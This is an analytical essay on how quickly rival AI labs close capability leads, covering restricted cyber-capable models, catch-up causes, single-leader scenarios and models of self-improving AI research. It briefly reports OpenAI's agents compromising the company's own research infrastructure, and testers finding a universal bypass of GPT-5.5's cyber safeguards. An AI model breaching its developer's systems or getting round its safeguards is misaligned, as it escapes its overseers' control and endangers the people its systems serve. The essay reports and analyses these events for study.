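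The figure is plausible for the single run it describes. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million processor-hours for a model of V3's design, close to the 2.8 million reported. The savings came largely from known engineering techniques. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Some people still doubt DeepSeek's numbers, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges.

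Other followers have trained their models with much less computing power than the leaders used. Epoch's estimates cover only final training runs, and it labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The scores come from its spring 2026 edition.

| Model | Released | Operations in training | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
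| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training computation. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with less than one-eightieth of that model's training computation. The comparison somewhat overstates how close the followers are, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Even so, the leader usually uses far more computation to reach a level of capability than a company that reaches it half a year later.

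### Mythos Preview: a lead kept off the market

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used the model to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

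Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model before defenders could repair their software. It therefore limited access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

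The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggests that a shortage of computing power may also have contributed. The model's high price is consistent with it being expensive to run. But Anthropic's safety concerns and the shortage could both have been real, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected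 company.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later the institute reported that the new model had finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The security researcher Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that anyone could use the OpenAI model. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

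OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5.5 to block dangerous requests. The institute's testers took six hours to find a way around these that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version was effective. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders at most a few weeks in which no comparable model was on general sale.

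Meanwhile, Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence about which model is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed. Anthropic may therefore have kept a small lead.

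How long the lead lasted depends on when one starts counting. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February, 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI's staff presumably also had GPT-5.5 before its release, so the gap between the two laboratories may have been much shorter, or even zero. OpenAI held first place on Epoch's public index from 5 March, although Anthropic was already using a model it considered far better than any it was selling.

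Customers could not buy Mythos Preview, but Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior American officials on what the model could do before announcing it (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). The government did not take over the company. It was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

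By June Anthropic had a stronger public model, Claude Fable 5, at the top of Epoch's index. On 6 October Anthropic opened its less restricted cyber models to any security professional who qualified.

### What let the others catch up

The Mythos case rules out several explanations that fit the other two. Anthropic never published the model's weights and outsiders could not buy access to it, so OpenAI had no obvious way to distil it. Sixteen days is far too short to read about a new model, train a rival and release it, so OpenAI must have been working towards the same abilities independently. According to The Decoder, the institute saw these cyber skills as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working without supervision. If so, any laboratory that made the same general progress would have acquired them at about the same time.

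Published methods mattered most in the case of o1. DeepSeek could combine the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017, with mixtures of experts, chains of thought and GRPO, all described in open papers. OpenAI's announcement showed everyone which combination was worth trying. The leading American companies now publish much less about their best models, but DeepSeek's papers have made the methods public again.

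The evidence on staff moves is weaker. Sernau, who was well placed to see it, complained that senior researchers were steadily leaving Google for OpenAI. Anthropic's founders brought experience from OpenAI, and Anthropic was the first to overtake GPT-4. There is no similar evidence for R1, and nobody has shown that departing employees took with them the methods that ended any of the three leads. Even if they take no documents, people who know which experiments failed are probably still valuable to a lab trying to catch up.

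Almost anyone with enough money can buy chips and cloud services, so a company without its own factories or data centres can still compete. Governments can restrict those sales. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek still came close to the frontier with the weaker H800, which suggests that the bans slow a follower without stopping it. The cloud companies also have reasons to support several laboratories. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Mythos Preview through their services, although Google sells rival models and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

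Investors behave in much the same way. Google has put money into Anthropic while competing with it. An investor who owns part of two laboratories loses less if either one falls behind, and has little reason to let the weaker one run out of money. This helps explain why several companies can pay for frontier training, though not how they learned to do it.

Distillation is the most disputed cause. In 2026, American laboratories accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the laboratories hold the query records, and the laboratories benefit if people believe that Chinese models are copies. Training on model outputs is common. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material for Mythos Preview, though it doesn't name those models and they may be its own.

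R1 shows how much a follower can do without a leader's reasoning to copy. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, and R1-Zero learned from a program that only checked its answers and their format. DeepSeek's base model may still have learned from ChatGPT's answers, since it was trained on an enormous amount of text when those answers were widespread online. Distillation may therefore have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but the jump from 15.6 to 77.9 percent came from its own reinforcement learning.

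Open weights have helped trailing developers far more than the leaders' closest rivals. LLaMA let thousands of people experiment with a capable model in 2023, and R1 gave every developer a reasoning model to study and build on. But no open-weight model has led Epoch's index, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need anyone else's published weights to build Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5. If every developer had kept its weights secret, several companies would probably still be at the frontier, with fewer and weaker ones behind them.

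### Why cost works both ways

High costs keep small teams out. Even DeepSeek's famously cheap training run needed 2,048 chips for two months, and a team would first have to pay for many failed experiments. Anthropic promised $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, which equals the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost.

But a laboratory that spends this much has to earn it back, and the easiest way is to sell the model. Rivals can then test what it does and how well, and persuade their own investors that the same thing is possible. OpenAI could hide o1's reasoning, but rivals could still see that the model did better when it reasoned for longer, because OpenAI was selling that improvement. Tegmark's Omegas avoided this problem by selling films. Real laboratories have found no product nearly as profitable as the model.

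Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview because it had other models to sell. It still described the model's capabilities in a system card of more than 240 pages, partly to persuade software makers to prepare. A company with large profits from another business could keep a model secret for longer. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, is best placed of the three leaders to do this. Epoch's database already includes one unreleased Google system, a mathematics assistant called AI co-mathematician, but has no score for it.

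Sales could also widen a lead over time. A company that earns more than its rivals can buy more chips, build better models and earn more still, even if everyone knows how the models work. *Decisive Economic Advantage* calls this the "hardware moat". In its 4,000 simulated races, 82 ended in permanent economic dominance through accumulation alone, mostly by this route. The median time to dominance was about 14 and a half years, whereas GPT-4, the longest-lasting leader since 2023, stayed in front for less than a year.

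## Why so many scenarios expected one leader

Yudkowsky, OpenAI's founders, Tegmark and Aschenbrenner described or feared a future with one project far ahead of the rest, but since 2023 rivals have matched every public lead within about a year. Some of these writers were wrong about how AI would develop, while others wrote warnings that readers later took for forecasts.

The crowded field also looks more predictable now than it did beforehand. Yudkowsky describes this effect, hindsight bias, in *Cognitive biases*: people who know an outcome think it was much easier to foresee than people who have to guess do. In 2018 Musk, who had helped to run OpenAI for two years, gave it no chance of being relevant next to Google unless it changed dramatically.

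### Mistakes about how AI would develop

Yudkowsky expected a small team to win because he thought AI needed a few missing insights and not much hardware. Byrnes still expects this, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he answers the objection that somebody would already have found such an insight. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could have made someone rich years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that nobody had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in mathematics despite a $1 million prize, although the proof might be simple.

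These examples show that people can overlook a valuable idea for a long time, but not that whoever finds it can stop others from using it. Any luggage maker could copy a wheeled suitcase after seeing one in a shop. One team can win with a secret insight only if the insight stays secret or gets results so quickly that others copy it too late.

Some expectations of a single leader rested on resources and faster research rather than a secret insight. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stays ahead with huge data centres and AI that speeds up its research. Musk feared Google because he thought it had all the money, computers and talent.

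Some scenarios also erred by comparing AI with weapons programmes instead of commercial technology. Bostrom used the races to build bombs, missiles and spacecraft to estimate how large a lead would typically be, and Aschenbrenner took the Manhattan Project as his model. Unlike weapons programmes, which hide their products from rivals, AI companies sell theirs. The comparison was less misleading about the number of contestants, since the second superpower caught up within five years in all six of Bostrom's races. It also does little to explain why Tegmark and Yudkowsky expected one leader, because Tegmark's Omegas run a streaming service and Yudkowsky relied more on human evolution.

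The weapons comparison has some basis, though. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The article also cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

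But a state that builds AGI first may gain less from it than the first nuclear power gained from the bomb. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, think that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it could drive an all-out race. Their alternative draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rather than on the race to build the first bomb.

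OpenAI's founders had a better reason to expect one leader, because the field was concentrated at the time. In 2017 Google had far more processors for AI research than Facebook or OpenAI, and the founders wrongly expected this imbalance to last.

Concentration can't explain Yudkowsky's view in 2008, when researchers were pursuing many different designs, or *AI 2027*, which was published when several companies were visibly close together. It also didn't convince everyone at the time. In 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, Christiano argued against expecting one project to gain a decisive advantage.

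### Warnings, stories and memory

A writer can describe a single leader without expecting one, as Tegmark did with the Omegas. Studying the worst case is sensible, just as engineers check whether a bridge would survive the heaviest possible load, but readers would be wrong to treat that case as the writer's best guess.

This defence doesn't cover Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027*, since both tried to predict what would happen. Writers looking for dangerous scenarios also didn't have to assume a single leader. Critch, for example, described a way humanity could go extinct without any company ever getting far ahead.

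Fiction may have influenced both writers and readers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that people have a "good-story bias": they overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story, because films and novels have made such scenarios familiar. Few films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, so that future can seem far-fetched even if it is much more likely than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots. He advised giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

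He was writing about extinction, but the bias could also affect ideas about who builds AI. A secret team on launch day is easier to picture than ten companies releasing new models every few months. Tegmark's story fits this explanation well. So does the main error in *AI 2027*, which names the leading American company but not its American rivals, and puts those rivals too far behind.

However, the 2013 race model has no characters and still ends with one winner. A close race can also make a good story. The bias toward vivid stories should therefore lead writers to a small cast, with or without a dominant company. Writers make an error if they mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. If only their readers do this, the readers have misread the scenario.

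People also seem to remember the single-leader texts better than the others. Later writers often quote Good's 1965 paragraph about the first ultraintelligent machine, but not his 1962 essay about two machines in rival countries. Byrnes complains that most AI safety researchers no longer ask whether the small-team scenario is true and instead laugh that anyone believed it. They leave out Hanson, who was arguing that there would be many developers on the same blog and at the same time as Yudkowsky.

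A count based on the most famous texts will probably exaggerate how common the single-leader view was, although not every famous text took that view. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which became well known because so much of it came true, has several leading laboratories. The exaggeration affects how people read the record, not how accurate any individual forecast was.

### How far AI has automated AI research

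Defenders of the single-leader scenarios can argue that it is too early to judge them. Many describe what happens once AI automates AI research, and a close race before that point could still end with one winner. The laboratories' own measurements suggest that this automation has begun but that people still direct the work.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of a coding agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

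These figures measure activity, which is easier to count than progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

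Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar stage, in which the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and this is speeding up its work. It says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

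$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI instantly did 80 percent of the work on a project, the remaining 20 percent would take as long as before, so the project would finish five times as fast. Coding is only part of a research project, so the actual gain from AI writing 80 percent of the code should be smaller.

Anthropic also considers three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people keep control while 100 employees do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks a stall is unlikely and sees itself on the second path. The single-leader scenarios mostly concern the third.

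### How a small lead could grow

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, estimates that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers now produce the biggest innovations in AI. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he compares replacing them with millions of AI copies to going from one family doing all AI research to the population of New York doing it. The first company to make that replacement could improve its software, use the improved software as a more capable research staff, and repeat.

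Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this loop. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. It holds computing power constant and lets research labour grow in proportion to software quality. Any acceleration in the simulation therefore comes from AI doing the research, and a company would not need extra chips to start it.

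The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how such a loop could affect the gap between a leader and a follower. The gap in the quality of their AI, Δ*x*, changes over time like this:

$$\frac{d(\Delta x)}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \Delta z$$

Here *φ* is a temporary head start, Δ*z* is the gap in how widely the two sides use AI, and *β* is how much they learn from using it. The most important number is *λ*, which determines whether a gap shrinks or compounds. *λ* is negative if followers copy faster than the leader pulls away.

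The quality gap is measured in logarithms. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 10 percent better and the other two terms are zero. After five years, the advantage is below 5 percent if *λ* is −0.15 a year, but the leader's technology is more than three times as good if *λ* is 0.5.

The RAND report's highest value for *λ* is 0.5, which comes from a rough calculation:

1. Software progress is now worth a doubling of computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms.
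2. Automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader, which adds three times 1.4, or 4.2.
3. Half of software progress counts towards the quality of the technology, which leaves 2.1.
4. Followers copy most of the improvement, but a quarter of it survives as a gap, which leaves 0.53. The report rounds this down.

This calculation gives the speed at which a leader with automated research pulls away from a rival without it. The model then uses the result as a compounding rate, so that a bigger gap grows faster, which is a stronger assumption than the calculation supports.

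In 1,942 of the 4,000 simulations, *λ* was positive and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This took about ten years on average, but only three in some simulations. Even a three-month head start was enough for a hundredfold gap in 39 to 46 percent of simulations, depending on how quickly investment responded, and a two-year head start was enough in 58 to 62 percent. If research compounds in this way, a lead as short as those of 2026 could be enough to produce such a gap.

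A follower would also find the leader's advantage hard to reverse. The author's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a test of a policy that slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware once its income was five times the follower's. The policy prevented a hundredfold gap in more than 90 percent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 percent of cases with it.

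These percentages depend on the range the author chose for *λ*, so they aren't probabilities of what will happen. Drawing *λ* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50 gave about five-eighths of the simulations a positive value from the start. The two sides are also whole economies, so the results are a better guide to rivalry between America and China than between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why the lead might stay small

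Automated researchers still need computers for their experiments. OpenAI calls computing power a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In a simple version of the formula, with computing power *K* and research labour *L* given equal weight, research output is

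$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{r} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labour but no more chips. Its output rises 30-fold if *σ* is 2, but only about doubles if *σ* is 0.5, and in that case even unlimited labour wouldn't raise it further. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of such a formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. People did nearly all the research in those years, so the data are only indirect evidence of what will happen once AI does it.

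A shortage of chips would slow every developer, but not necessarily equally. If one company bought far more chips than its rivals, the shortage would protect its lead. The leading companies would stay close together only if they had similar access to computing power.

Rivals may also automate their research at about the same time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a public site where people compare models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, people should prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. Companies with such similar models are unlikely to automate their research years apart. The leaders also sell coding agents, so a follower can use a rival's best agents unless the rival withholds them.

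The RAND report's highest value for *λ* assumes that only the leader automates. By the same arithmetic, if no rival caught up for a year, the leader's technology would improve by about 70 percent relative to a rival's. If the rival automated seven weeks after the leader and got the same speed-up, the leader's added advantage would be only about 7 percent.

Leaks could shrink the lead further, although automation might make some kinds less common. As Bostrom noted, a company that needs fewer human researchers has fewer people who can leave for a competitor. But its secrets would then be concentrated in a model, and someone who stole it would get the automated researchers as well as their results.

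The frontrunner may also have to slow down for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Two weeks is more than a quarter of a seven-week lead. Further restrictions in August cut the computing power for its most advanced class of models by 59 percent in a week. But OpenAI moved most of the freed computing power to training and experiments on other models, so its research probably suffered less than the size of the cut suggests.

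### What each side should expect

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether further automation will make AI progress accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because people who disagree also make different assumptions about how AI research works. Lead times are a more direct test of whether one developer will win, since the two views imply different patterns in how leads change.

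| Measure | If leads compound | If leads don't compound |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the closest rival to catch up | Grows from weeks to many months, until nobody catches up | Stays at weeks or a few months |
| Changes of leader between companies | Become rare and then stop | Continue |
| Lag of the best open-weight model | Grows well beyond four to six months | Stays about the same or shrinks |
| Gap in index points | Grows faster than the rate of progress | Grows no faster than the rate of progress |

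The last row shows that the leader's margin in points can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. If automation doubled everyone's rate of progress, a seven-week lead would equal nearly 4 points on Epoch's index instead of about 2.

So far there is little sign of a lead compounding. The leading companies were still overtaking one another in late 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed much of their programming to AI. Stanford HAI does find that the best closed model's advantage over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. But closed models have many advantages besides automated research, and the best closed model's lead over other closed models stayed small.

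The years 2028 to 2030 should provide a better test if the forecasts of automation are roughly right. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher falls in that period, as do the median dates that Kokotajlo (mid-2028) and Lifland (mid-2030) gave in April 2026 for AI that can replace a company's programmers. Someone who expects a late, sudden takeoff could reasonably say that even this milestone comes too early to test that view. But if leads were still short well after full automation, they could not reasonably claim that as support for the single-leader view.

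Public rankings could also fail to show a company's compounding lead if it kept its best model for its own research. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Comparable figures from several companies would help show whether one was automating its research much faster than the others.

### Leaving the number of developers open

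Some recent scenario writers avoid predicting whether there will be one leader or many. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. They vary in whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) uses a similar set of eight scenarios to explore how centralised or decentralised development and ownership of AGI could help or harm the United States.

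The main benefit is being able to consider the speed of AI progress separately from its concentration in one company. Good's argument concerned only speed, but many later writers assumed that a fast takeoff would produce a single winner. A government can also ask what it would do if many companies made fast progress, or if progress slowed and one company still dominated. CFG wants policymakers to look for policies that would work in several of these futures.

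The number of capable developers changes during CFG's scenario "Plateau". In one ending, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough after its rivals have given up on larger models. The rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods, and an American open-weight company matches it four months later. That is close to the measured lag of open-weight models in 2026, although the best real ones are Chinese.

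The rest of "Plateau" has been less accurate. It predicted that a European company would almost match the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025, but Mistral was about 17 months behind the frontier in September 2026. It also predicted that progress would level off and investment would dry up by late 2026, and neither has happened. But CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, and one wrong scenario out of ten doesn't discredit the set. Somebody will probably be able to point to one of the ten as a good description of 2029, even if CFG had no idea which it would be.

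Dividing the possibilities into one dominant actor or many competitors also leaves no obvious place for the present field, in which three companies share the frontier and none dominates. CFG's scenario "Big AI" is closer to this, since a few companies gain control in it after deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models. A set of scenarios that varied the frontrunner's lead from two weeks to two years would be easier to check, though harder to turn into a story.
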